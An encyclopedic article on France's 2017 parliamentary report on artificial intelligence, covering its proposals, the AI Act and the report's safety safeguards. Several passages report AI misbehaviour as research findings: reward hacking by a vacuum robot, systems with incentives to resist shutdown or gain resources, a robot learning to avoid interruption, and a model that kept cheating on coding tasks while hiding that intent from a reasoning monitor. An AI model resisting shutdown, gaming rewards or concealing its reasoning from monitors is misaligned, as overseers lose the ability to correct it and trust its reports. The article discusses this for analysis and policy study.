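# Safety, ethics and accountability in France's 2017 parliamentary report on artificial intelligence

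## The report and its fifteen proposals

*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), by Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, is a French parliamentary report on artificial intelligence. De Ganay, a deputy, and Gillot, a senator, wrote it as rapporteurs for the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST), the French Parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment, which adopted it on 14 March 2017. An official English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, followed in April. The report contains nearly two hundred pages of analysis, followed by fifteen numbered proposals. The proposals range from school computing lessons to industrial policy, but a good part of the report concerns safety and ethics: how far the law should constrain research, what people may demand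 of algorithms and robots, who pays when an autonomous machine does harm, and whether such a machine could be a legal person.

### OPECST and the inquiry

Parliament created OPECST by a law of 8 July 1983. Seventeen deputies and eighteen senators sat on it in March 2017. Its task is to anticipate scientific and technological questions that legislators may have to settle, and to explain risks and opportunities that they would otherwise struggle to identify. Its reports are advisory and do not oblige ministers to act, so their proposals take effect only if the Government or a later bill adopts them. Its president, the deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut, reminded his colleagues at the adoption meeting that the office can study only questions that others refer to it.

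The Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST to study AI on 29 February 2016. About two weeks later AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned British company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. De Ganay and Gillot, whom OPECST appointed as rapporteurs on 18 May, took this as confirmation that the committee had asked at the right moment. According to their summary sheet, de Ganay represented the Loiret for the centre-right party Les Républicains, and Gillot was a senator for the Val d'Oise in the Socialist and Republican group. The office's rules required a feasibility study before any full inquiry. The rapporteurs presented theirs on 28 June 2016. It found that OPECST had already covered robots and the law, digital health and drones, but had never examined AI as a whole.

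The presidential and parliamentary elections of 2017 then cut the work short. Parliament's business stopped at the end of February, which left the rapporteurs little more than six months, and they called the result exploratory. They held private hearings in Paris and visited Geneva, Britain, the United States and Brussels. Their witnesses disagreed widely, and included the president of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle, which wants a worldwide legal ban on AI research. On 19 January 2017 they held a day of public hearings at the Senate, which some 97,000 people watched live on Facebook.

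The day's five round tables covered the technologies, research strategy, social and economic effects, ethics, and law. According to de Ganay and Gillot's volume of annexes, the law round table included several people whose ideas the rapporteurs weighed in their legal analysis. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, had drafted a resolution on civil law rules for robots that the Parliament adopted four weeks later. Alain Bensoussan, a Paris lawyer, was campaigning for robots to have rights. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin headed the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

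### What the rapporteurs left out

Six months was too short to cover everything, so de Ganay and Gillot divided the subject into nine fields and chose among them. They prioritized public research, private research, and the philosophical and ethical, political and legal, and educational questions. They gave less priority to economic, industrial and financial questions, which were further from OPECST's scientific remit. They thought medical uses deserved a separate report and mentioned them mostly as illustrations. They touched on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, only where it raised ethical questions about AI.

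The rapporteurs set aside military uses altogether because the matter belongs largely to international regulation and because secrecy would have made information very hard to get. Both reasons are fair, but the omission makes the report less useful to anyone reading it for its views on safety. Medicine and weapons are two of the settings in which a faulty system can most directly kill someone, and the rapporteurs examined neither in depth, though they gave several pages to self-driving cars.

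The rapporteurs approached artificial intelligence mainly through ethics because it cut across all the fields they had kept within the report's scope. This also suited their reluctance to propose binding rules for such a fast-changing technology.

### The AI they had in view

An algorithm is a finite, unambiguous sequence of operations that turns an input into a result. Computing mostly deals with problems that have a known good algorithm, and people tend to reserve the name "artificial intelligence" for problems that don't. The name dates from a 1956 summer school at Dartmouth College. From the start, researchers followed two broad approaches. In the symbolic approach, programmers write down facts and rules of reasoning, and the machine applies them. In the connectionist approach, the machine adjusts itself to examples.

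The second approach had pulled far ahead by 2017 because, as the report explains, a complicated task has too many possible inputs for a programmer to write out the right behaviour for each. Machine learning avoids this problem by letting the computer tune a model on data. When the data come with the correct answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", the learning is supervised. Most of the successful systems of the time learned this way. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, told the Collège de France in 2016 that learning without such labels remained an unsolved scientific problem.

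The model that mattered most was the artificial neural network. Each artificial "neuron" takes in several numbers, $x_1$ to $x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

If the sum passes a threshold, the neuron outputs a positive value; otherwise it outputs zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a deep network has dozens or hundreds of layers. During training, the network's output is compared with the right answer, and a procedure called backpropagation carries the error back through the layers and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This repeats until the predictions are good. The ideas date from the 1940s and 1980s, but in the 2010s data became more plentiful and processors faster. A gigabyte of disk storage cost around 10 million dollars in the 1950s and four cents in 2015. By 2016, ImageNet, a public collection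 for training and comparing image-recognition programs, held labels for ten million pictures.

AlphaGo combined a deep network with reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo search. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward for the ones that turn out well. Monte Carlo search explores possible continuations of a game by random sampling. In January 2017, while the inquiry was still running, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus program beat four professional players over 120,000 hands of poker, a game in which players hide their cards and may bluff.

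The narrowness and opacity of these systems shaped the proposals. Gillot told OPECST that AlphaGo might be the best Go player of all time, yet it could not tell a cat from a dog. Chatbots mostly answered single questions and kept no memory of the exchange. General-purpose language models came later. The systems were also "black boxes", meaning that no one could follow their route from input to output. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat told the rapporteurs that a scientist building a model by hand uses perhaps ten variables, while a learning algorithm may use millions. Nobody writes the rule that a deep network ends up following, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of why such networks performed so well.

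### The fifteen proposals

De Ganay and Gillot grouped their proposals under the three adjectives of the title. "Controlled" (*maîtrisée*) means that AI should be as safe, transparent and fair as possible. "Useful" means that it should respect humanist values and benefit everyone. "Demystified" reflects their belief that public resistance to AI comes largely from unfounded, alarmist visions. They counted among these the imminent arrival of superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human abilities in every area.

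| Heading | No. | Proposal | Safety or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1 | Avoid overly strong legal constraints on research; make any rules European or international | Yes |
| | 2 | Encourage safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots; draw up a charter | Yes |
| | 3 | Teach ethics in specialist AI and robotics degrees | Yes |
| | 4 | Have a national ethics institute lead public debate | Yes |
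| | 5 | Retrain workers as the labour market changes | |
| Useful | 6 | Restore basic and public research, and encourage cooperation with private research | Yes |
| | 7 | Build European champions and support small firms | |
| | 8 | Steer research investment towards social benefit | Yes |
| | 9 | Widen university courses; create at least one centre of excellence | |
| | 10 | Organise national prize competitions for researchers | |
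| | 11 | Improve diversity and the place of women in AI research | Yes |
| Demystified | 12 | Teach computing, including AI, in schools | |
| | 13 | Inform the public through campaigns, a trade fair and television | |
| | 14 | Prepare the public for AI's practical consequences | |
| | 15 | Watch for sensational and alarmist uses of the idea of AI | Yes |

The headings are at best a rough guide to which proposals concern safety. Proposal 5, on retraining, is listed under "controlled", while some proposals that affect safety are listed elsewhere. De Ganay and Gillot justified Proposal 6, on funding for basic research, by arguing that only such research can solve the problems of explaining algorithms and of bias in data. They supported Proposal 11, on diversity in the profession, partly because they expected a more varied profession to be more alert to discrimination in algorithms. Under Proposal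 8, they wanted money to go to health, disability and disaster management, so that applied research would not serve only high-frequency trading. Proposal 15 concerns the ethics of talking about AI. It would have the advertising industry's self-regulator check claims about AI, and would encourage journalism schools to teach balanced coverage.

### Proposals and opinions

The rapporteurs discuss some issues without making proposals about them, and readers can easily mistake this discussion for recommendations. The main example is legal liability, which none of the fifteen proposals addresses. It appears only in the analysis, on pages 153 to 157 of the first volume, where the rapporteurs review the kinds of liability that might apply to an accident with a robot. They remark that one could imagine several parties each bearing a share, but they do not ask the Government to change the law.

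On pages 143 and 144 of the analysis, the rapporteurs express strong reservations about legal personality for robots, meaning the status of holding rights and duties in one's own name. Proposal 2 itself does not mention the subject, but one sentence of its commentary specifies that the charter would not endorse such a status. OPECST voted on the whole document, so the analysis is more than the private views of two members. However, the rapporteurs put forward only the fifteen proposals for action, and the rest of the report is opinion.

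### The adoption debate

The vote on 14 March was unanimous, subject to drafting corrections, but members raised objections first. Bruno Sido, a senator and the office's first vice-president, rejected Proposal 5 because OPECST does not handle social or fiscal questions. He also doubted the need for Proposal 11, since he knew of no sexism in science. Gillot answered that Proposal 11 concerned bias in algorithms as well as the make-up of the profession. Le Déaut and the senator Fabienne Keller thought the proposals too French for an international subject, and Le Déaut suggested that UNESCO might supervise the field. He also wanted the conclusion to restate that every intelligent machine must remain under human control. Gillot agreed, but the printed conclusion contains no such sentence.

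The rapporteurs recorded one disagreement between themselves. Gillot, speaking for herself, wanted to consider charging social contributions on robots and autonomous software that replace human workers. The money would supplement existing contributions and fund unemployment, health and pension insurance, not the state budget. She distinguished this from the "robot tax" that Benoît Hamon, her party's presidential candidate, was proposing. She thought that tax would send researchers a bad signal.

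De Ganay opposed any special levy, including hers, on much the same ground. He argued that value-added tax and corporation tax already covered these activities, and that the state could widen them where they did not. Le Déaut asked where the boundary lies between a robot and an ordinary machine, which seems the harder problem for either kind of levy. Gillot replied that she was offering an idea to consider, not a proposal, which left his question unanswered. Her idea stayed in the analysis, along with de Ganay's objection.

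The two rapporteurs stressed that their position was a balance that should shift with new discoveries and uses, and they asked for their proposals to be debated again as the science advanced. They also wanted OPECST to continue the work in 2017 and 2018. De Ganay called this request a sort of "proposal zero", borrowing from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Le Déaut pointed out that they would first have to win re-election.

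## Whether to restrict AI research by law or guide it by ethics

In the first of their fifteen proposals, De Ganay and Gillot advised against overly strong legal constraints on AI research and preferred European or international rules to French ones. Their proposals on ethics therefore had to address much of what a statute might otherwise have covered.

### The case against legal constraint

The rapporteurs were chiefly worried about the precautionary principle, which France added to its constitution in 2005 for harm to the environment. It obliges public authorities to act against damage that could be serious and irreversible, even when science has not established that the damage will occur. The rapporteurs argued that applying the principle broadly would limit AI research in advance, which they considered too easy a solution and contrary to the scientific spirit. Their argument is a little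 unfair, since the constitution requires risk assessment and provisional, proportionate measures, and a government could provide both without restricting research.

The rapporteurs also appealed to the national interest, arguing that France could not rival the United States, China or Japan directly but had strengths in AI research that it could lose. They counted thirteen French winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, against fourteen for the United States. Stéphane Mallat had told them that almost all graduates of the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure left France straight after their studies. A restriction on research in France alone would have given these graduates another reason to leave.

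International rules avoid this problem because they bind every competitor, so none is put at a disadvantage. European rules, which the rapporteurs would also have accepted, only partly avoid it, because all three competitors they named are outside Europe.

The rapporteurs' last argument was that strict measures would make AI systems more expensive to market and to bring into line with the law. But these are mostly costs of selling products, which the rapporteurs were more open to regulating. In a footnote on page 144, they suggested that autonomous AI systems might one day have to go through a period of testing and observation before mass sale, as medicines do. This was not one of their fifteen proposals, and de Ganay told OPECST that he saw no gaping legal void to fill. Still, compulsory testing would be a heavier constraint than any of the proposals, which suggests that the rapporteurs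 meant the leniency of Proposal 1 more for laboratories than for the market.

The report also opposed letting engineers make the rules. It quoted a provocative remark by the law professor Albert de Lapradelle that engineers make the law with their inventions. It answered that legislators should make the law, after a public debate that included ordinary citizens as well as scientists and entrepreneurs.

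### Ethics in place of law

The charter in Proposal 2 was the main substitute for legislation. It would have no legal force, but would codify good practice in AI and robotics and set safety, transparency and fairness as aims. The rapporteurs wanted an international charter, or a European one if that failed, and they expected it to take time. They cited the IEEE, the world association of electrical and electronics engineers, which had published a first draft of ethical guidance on autonomous systems in December 2016. They thought the charter might also propose a ban on killer robots, but considered arms treaties a better place for that debate.

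States and companies can agree on a non-binding charter faster than on a treaty, and can revise it more easily as the technology changes. But a company can sign a charter and ignore it, and the rapporteurs gave nobody the job of checking compliance.

Proposal 3 relies on the judgement of individual researchers. Degrees that deal with algorithms, AI and robotics would systematically include ethics teaching, through workshops, debates and practical scenarios. The rapporteurs did not want a lecture course that students could pass just by attending. CERNA, the ethics commission of France's public digital research bodies, could take part.

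Under Proposal 4, a national institute or commission would lead public debate on the ethics of AI and robotics. It would also study unforeseen side effects, coordinate research on explaining algorithms and make suggestions to the Government. The rapporteurs wanted social scientists, associations and NGOs to join the specialists. They thought private companies could pay part of the cost, and mentioned the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had formed in September 2016.

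This funding idea is hard to reconcile with a concern de Ganay raised at the OPECST adoption meeting. He wondered whether the technology giants and Elon Musk were talking up the risk of a dominating AI to avoid discussing immediate problems such as privacy and the use of data. The rapporteurs gave them the benefit of the doubt. An institute that partly depended on these companies' money would have been poorly placed to investigate that suspicion.

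Proposal 8 would influence research through funding, by favouring socially useful applications. Proposal 15, on alarmist portrayals of AI, is an exception. The rapporteurs stressed freedom of expression and suggested a non-binding professional code for companies that use "AI" as a marketing label, but they also wrote that the measures could draw on existing legislation or on professional codes. They were thus willing to consider using law to address how AI is portrayed, although they warned against too much legislation on AI research.

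### Calls for a ban, a moratorium and more research

The Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), which filed its statutes on 18 July 2015, regards research aimed at superhuman AI as illegitimate and dangerous. Its members lobby for a worldwide ban, which they believe is the only way to save humanity from a disastrous future. The rapporteurs found the case made by its president, Cédric Sauviat, well constructed but his analysis excessive or even unfounded. They saw the association as a symptom of anxiety, since France was apparently the only country to have such an association. They did not explain in that passage which of his premises was wrong. In a footnote, they invite readers to look at the association's website, which has background images from *Metropolis* and *The Matrix*.

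At the end of 2016, the economist Jacques Attali, a former adviser to President Mitterrand, called for a moratorium on AI technologies. The rapporteurs recorded only that his call had surprised de Ganay.

De Ganay and Gillot paid much more attention to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit based near MIT and Harvard, released on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). They blamed the letter for starting the public debate in an alarmist tone. They described it as a warning about AI's dangers and a call for ethical rules and a code of conduct for research. They wrote that no serious argument supported its warning about a "presumed risk of malicious drift".

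The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), differs from this description. Its signatories wrote that the potential benefits of AI were huge and might even include the end of disease and poverty. They asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that the systems do what people want. They did not predict malice or call for a code of conduct or legal restrictions.

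Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) published the letter in *AI Magazine* as a *Letter to the Editor*. Its ten named authors included Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founders of DeepMind. Yann LeCun also signed it. The rapporteurs quoted LeCun and Suleyman in support of their own scepticism about strong AI, although both men had put their names to the letter.

### The argument behind the letter

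The letter is only a few paragraphs long, and its reasons are in a document that accompanied it. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins by arguing that few researchers would say with great confidence that AI has only a negligible chance of surpassing people in most cognitive tasks. Confident predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The probability need not be high to justify precautions, just as people insure their homes against fire without expecting one.

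Russell and colleagues left this comparison in words, but it amounts to a simple inequality. Let $p$ be the probability of the harm, $L$ the loss if it happens, and $r$ the share of the risk that research would remove. Research that costs $C$ is then worth paying for when

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

For a modest research programme, $C$ is small, so a small $p$ is enough to justify it. For AFCIA's ban, $C$ includes every benefit that AI research would have brought, so the same worry does much less to justify it. Someone who takes $L$ to be human extinction may still favour a ban, but the letter's signatories did not ask for one.

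Russell and colleagues were concerned about harm that requires no malice. Even if engineers prove that a system will meet a requirement $\psi$ whenever its environment satisfies an assumption $\phi$, the system can still do damage if $\phi$ is false or $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, and score very well. A more powerful system with a badly chosen goal could do far more damage.

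Such a system might also be hard to correct. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, because either could leave the task unfinished. It also has a reason to gain resources, information and freedom of action, since these help with almost any task.

The paper does not prove that either tendency would occur; it relies on earlier theoretical work for both, and Russell and colleagues called for experiments on simple systems that display them. They also quoted an expert panel of 2008–09 whose members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines, but still wanted more research on it. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have found the argument unpersuasive, but the rapporteurs were wrong to claim that there was no serious argument at all. They themselves proposed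 an emergency stop on AI systems (Proposal 2), and the paper gives a reason why one might fail.

### Whether superintelligence was a fantasy

The rapporteurs dismissed the letter largely because they did not believe in the danger. They called superintelligence in the short or medium term pure fantasy, though they were much less sure about the long term. Gillot told OPECST that it makes no sense to deny strong AI is possible, but that nobody can scientifically demonstrate that it is imminent or say when it will come.

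This is a good reply to Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google who had predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence in 2045. The rapporteurs treated him as the main source of the fear. But if the date can't be established, nobody can be sure it is far off. Russell and colleagues had given no date, and their argument does not need one. The rapporteurs still wanted the public information campaigns in Proposal 13 to tell people that strong AI remained unlikely.

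Some of their evidence concerned what machines could do, and it was fair for its time. The roboticist Raja Chatila pointed out that robots could not build general, usable knowledge of their surroundings. The philosophers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had noted decades of broken promises about intelligent computers. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, however, thought strong AI might arrive sooner than expected.

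The rapporteurs also heard evidence about understanding and consciousness, and found John Searle's "Chinese room" persuasive. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are good enough to convince a Chinese speaker, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer following rules does not understand either. Even if he is right, this does little to settle whether AI is dangerous, because the risks in the 2015 paper depend on what a system does rather than on whether it understands.

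An older argument, which de Ganay and Gillot quoted in a footnote, also depends on what a machine can do, whether or not it understands anything. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and so set off an intelligence explosion.

The rapporteurs' evidence about performance is out of date. In 2017 they could point to a program that excelled at Go but could do nothing else. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, large generative models can now produce text, audio, images and video and perform a wide range of tasks. This breadth removes one of the rapporteurs' main reasons for thinking superintelligence remote, although it does not amount to superintelligence.

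The rapporteurs were right in March 2017 that superintelligence was not imminent, but they were too confident in calling it a "fantasy" for the medium term as well, because they could not know how long AI systems would remain limited to narrow tasks.

### Research and products under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, treats research much as Proposal 1 recommends. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The Act also exempts research and testing on products before they reach the market. The reasons given in the preamble (*Recital 25*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) are to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

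The exemption does not extend to other AI systems that researchers use, and tests in real-world conditions have their own rules. Under the Act's preamble, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so the EU too relies on ethics where the Act does not apply. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that uses an unreleased model for its own work, because the company has arguably put the model into service and its purpose may not be purely scientific.

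The Act goes far beyond the fifteen proposals in regulating products. Makers of high-risk systems must set up risk management, logging and human oversight before selling them, according to the European Commission. These requirements resemble the footnote's idea of testing AI like medicines. However, makers of most stand-alone systems carry out the assessment themselves, whereas a public agency decides whether a drug may be sold.

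Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risks", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The 2024 text presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can change the threshold.

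The EU has since postponed part of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems should have applied from August 2026, as the National Law Review notes, but will now apply sixteen months later. The European Commission gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
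|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

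The delay did not affect the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the office has had full investigation and enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

The Act resembles Proposal 1, but this is not evidence that OPECST influenced it. Any legislator who wanted a single European market and a strong research sector might have made the same choices, and Recital 25 does not mention the French report.

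### The charter, the ethics institute and later French reports

Like the charter, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, is international and non-binding. Le Déaut had suggested UNESCO for such a role at the meeting that adopted the French report, though this does not show that he or the rapporteurs brought the Recommendation about. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a stronger instrument because it binds the states that ratify it.

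Proposal 4 called for an institute to lead public debate, and France has divided that work between separate bodies. It set up a pilot committee on digital ethics in 2019 and made it permanent in 2024. In 2025 the Government added INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. The committee is closer to what the proposal described, because INESIA's work is technical.

The link to later French reports is easier to show. In September 2017 the Government asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy, to help define a national AI strategy. His report, *Donner du sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, appeared in March 2018. He counted the OPECST report among the excellent sources his team could start from, and later praised its quality at an OPECST hearing with Bertrand Pailhès, the coordinator of the national strategy. Villani's team therefore knew the report and drew on it, but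 he also credited several other sources, and his praise does not show that any particular proposal entered the strategy.

OPECST returned to the subject in 2024 at the joint request of the governing bureaus of both chambers. At the meeting to examine the new report, OPECST described it as an extension of the 2017 work. In the report, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin compared France's AI strategy with nearly twenty others and analysed about ten projects for the global governance of AI. They made 18 recommendations, five of them for France to support at the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The attention to global governance continues Proposal 1's preference for international rules.

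Calls for a ban have also continued, and they now come from outside France too. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement, which has 134,015 signatures, is narrower than AFCIA's demand for an end to all AI research but goes well beyond the institute's 2015 letter.

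## What safe, transparent and fair systems would require

In Proposal 2, the rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, called for safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots. The commentary on it is about two pages long but contains nearly all the technical safeguards they put forward. They wanted systems that do not discriminate and that people can switch off, and they wanted people to be able to reconstruct what a system did, understand its decisions and know when they are dealing with a machine. The rapporteurs were not sure that anyone could meet these demands, but thought them worth setting as goals.

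### Switching a system off

The rapporteurs wanted every AI system and robot to have a "red button", physical or virtual. This changed little for factory robots, because European machinery law already required an emergency stop on most machines. Software is harder to stop this way, since a program may run on many computers at once and have no single switch.

Since 2016 Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf had been studying how AI could set off a military crisis without anyone intending harm. In their scenario, the danger comes from a chain of human choices and automatic mechanisms, each harmless by itself. This scenario fits poorly with the rapporteurs' dismissal of the 2015 open letter, whose supporting paper was also about unintended harm.

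They also cited Google's concern that a learning system might learn to stop people from interrupting it. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had analysed the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Suppose a robot earns more reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes inside. Whenever it rains, its owner switches it off and carries it in, so it loses the reward. After enough rain the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner only wanted to keep it dry.

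Some learning rules avoid this. In Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Because of the maximum, the program values the new situation by the best action available there, whatever actually happens next. A human who steps in and forces a different action therefore doesn't distort the estimate. But this result concerns what a system learns from past interruptions. It is less reassuring about a system that can plan, and so can work out in advance that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

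The rapporteurs concede that a sudden stop can have serious and unpredictable consequences. In a footnote, they describe an operator who must choose quickly between the harm of a malfunction and the harm of stopping. A car that cuts its engine in the fast lane is one example. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with this better than the proposal did, because it requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which designers must define beforehand.

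Another drawback of a remote stop button is that it needs a connection, which could give hackers an opportunity to attack. The report's pages on hacking cite John Krafcik, the head of Google's sister company Waymo, who explained that its self-driving cars do without a permanent connection to the cloud to reduce that opportunity.

Raja Chatila told the rapporteurs that the red button was good but "already too late". He wanted people to observe a system's state constantly and catch any deviation before it caused trouble, especially if AI one day ran something like a large city's electricity supply. He was right about systems that act faster than a person can react. But an observer who spots a deviation still needs a way to act on it, so his proposal supplements the button. AI companies now monitor their own agents in a similar way, though they have sometimes missed misbehaviour.

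CERNA had asked whether a robot may, or even must, sometimes prevent its user from switching it off, and on what grounds. The rapporteurs quoted the question and left it to further research. When Le Déaut said at the adoption meeting that every machine must stay under human control, Gillot replied that this was the red button. An off switch is weaker than human control, because a person can hold the switch to a system without understanding or directing what it does. Le Déaut then asked for a sentence on human control in the conclusion, but the printed version contains only a general statement that people can and must identify, anticipate and control the risks.

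### Reconstructing what a system did

Under Proposal 2, AI systems would keep a log of events in order, each with its date and time, much as aircraft carry recorders that investigators use to reconstruct the last minutes of a flight. French and English speakers also call a flight recorder a "black box", but the rapporteurs noted that it has nothing to do with the black boxes of deep learning.

If a bank's neural network refused a loan, a good log would show the applicant's data, the version of the network, a score of, say, 0.43, the required score of 0.50 and the refusal. An investigator could use it to check whether an income figure was out of date or a clerk had overridden the result. But the log would not explain why the score was 0.43. The bank could also record the output of every artificial neuron, but even this complete account of the calculation would not help the applicant understand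 the refusal.

De Ganay and Gillot wanted logs that would make it possible to trace a system's last decisions and the reasons for them. Engineers could have started work on tracing decisions in 2017, but tracing the reasons depends on explainability, which the rapporteurs admitted deep learning lacked. Logs help a little with this, because an investigator who has the inputs and the exact version of the network can rerun a case with one fact changed. The investigator might find, for example, that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved after two more years in the same job. That is useful to know, although it doesn't explain how the network works internally.

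Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, so they may also be available as evidence in court. Article 12 doesn't require the logs to include the reasons for a system's decisions.

### Explaining a decision

The rapporteurs wrote that the opacity of deep learning "remains entirely to be solved". They pointed to one French project, TransAlgo, a scientific platform for testing algorithms. The Conseil général de l'économie, which advises the economy ministry, had recommended such a platform in December 2016, and Inria, the national computing research institute, launched it in 2017 with Nozha Boujemaa in charge. The National Digital Council was to collect evidence about online platforms from citizens and professionals, while regulators and consumer groups were to report the problems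 they saw most often.

De Ganay and Gillot praised TransAlgo but thought that one institute was not enough, and that its partners were sharing experience more than doing research together. In Proposal 6, they called for basic research on explainability, funded by grants that ran longer than the usual three to five years. They did not estimate the cost of this research, but Bertrand Braunschweig of Inria estimated that French AI research as a whole needed about 100 million euros a year for ten years.

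A tester can feed a platform thousands of invented profiles and show that it treats women worse than men, but finding out why is a problem for basic research. Since 2020, a state service called PEReN has given French regulators technical help with such testing.

Basic research has made some progress on the mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, and the model combined them into 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The problem is therefore no longer "entirely" unsolved, but nobody can yet reliably explain a given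 decision.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them easier to check. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that reading this written reasoning has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warns that it may stop working under different training methods. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment at OpenAI that showed how this can happen. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

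This matters for explainability because the rapporteurs wanted people to be able to check and contest what a system does. A fluent explanation of a decision doesn't help them do that if it omits what drove the decision. A regulator who punished companies for embarrassing explanations might even make things worse, by giving them a reason to train their systems to leave out the embarrassing details.

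### Transparent methods "at equal performance"

Until research could explain deep networks, the rapporteurs wanted a preference for methods that people could already follow. They did not think public authorities should choose between technologies, but wrote that transparent ones should have priority "at equal performance". Their example was the Bayesian network, in which a designer links variables such as "smoker" and "lung disease" and attaches a table of probabilities to each link. The probability of any combination of values is then

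$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

and a reader can inspect every term. This works well for ten variables. With ten thousand, a reader could still inspect any term but could hardly follow the whole, so calling such systems transparent without qualification was too generous.

The preference for transparent methods applies only "at equal performance", so it now has no effect for language, images and computer code. The strongest systems in these areas are all neural networks, and no transparent method performs nearly as well.

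The rapporteurs' rule is still useful for decisions that rest on a few columns of data about a person. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often do as well as opaque ones for such decisions. In one of her examples, a list of three or four rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Public bodies make many decisions of this kind, so the rule is most useful where citizens are most likely to want an explanation.

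If a transparent model is right 84% of the time and an opaque one 85%, the rapporteurs' rule gives no reason to prefer the transparent one, though many people would gladly give up a point of accuracy for a decision they could contest. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council set stricter requirements that apply regardless of performance. It held that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation. Officials must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked.

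### Bias in the data and bias in the rules

De Ganay and Gillot called bias one of the biggest problems of machine learning and said it comes more from the data than from the algorithms. Algorithms trained on records of a society's past decisions will reproduce its discrimination unless somebody corrects the records. One researcher told them that algorithms are "stupid" and do not detect bias.

That is often true, but accurate data can produce unequal results as well. Suppose that 90% of the people in a dataset belong to group A and 10% to group B, just as in the population. Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average error,

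$$0.9\,e_A + 0.1\,e_B$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the error rates for the two groups. A change that lowers $e_A$ by one percentage point and raises $e_B$ by five still cuts the average by 0.4 points, so training will favour it. Every record may be correct. The harm to group B comes from the engineers' decision to minimise the average.

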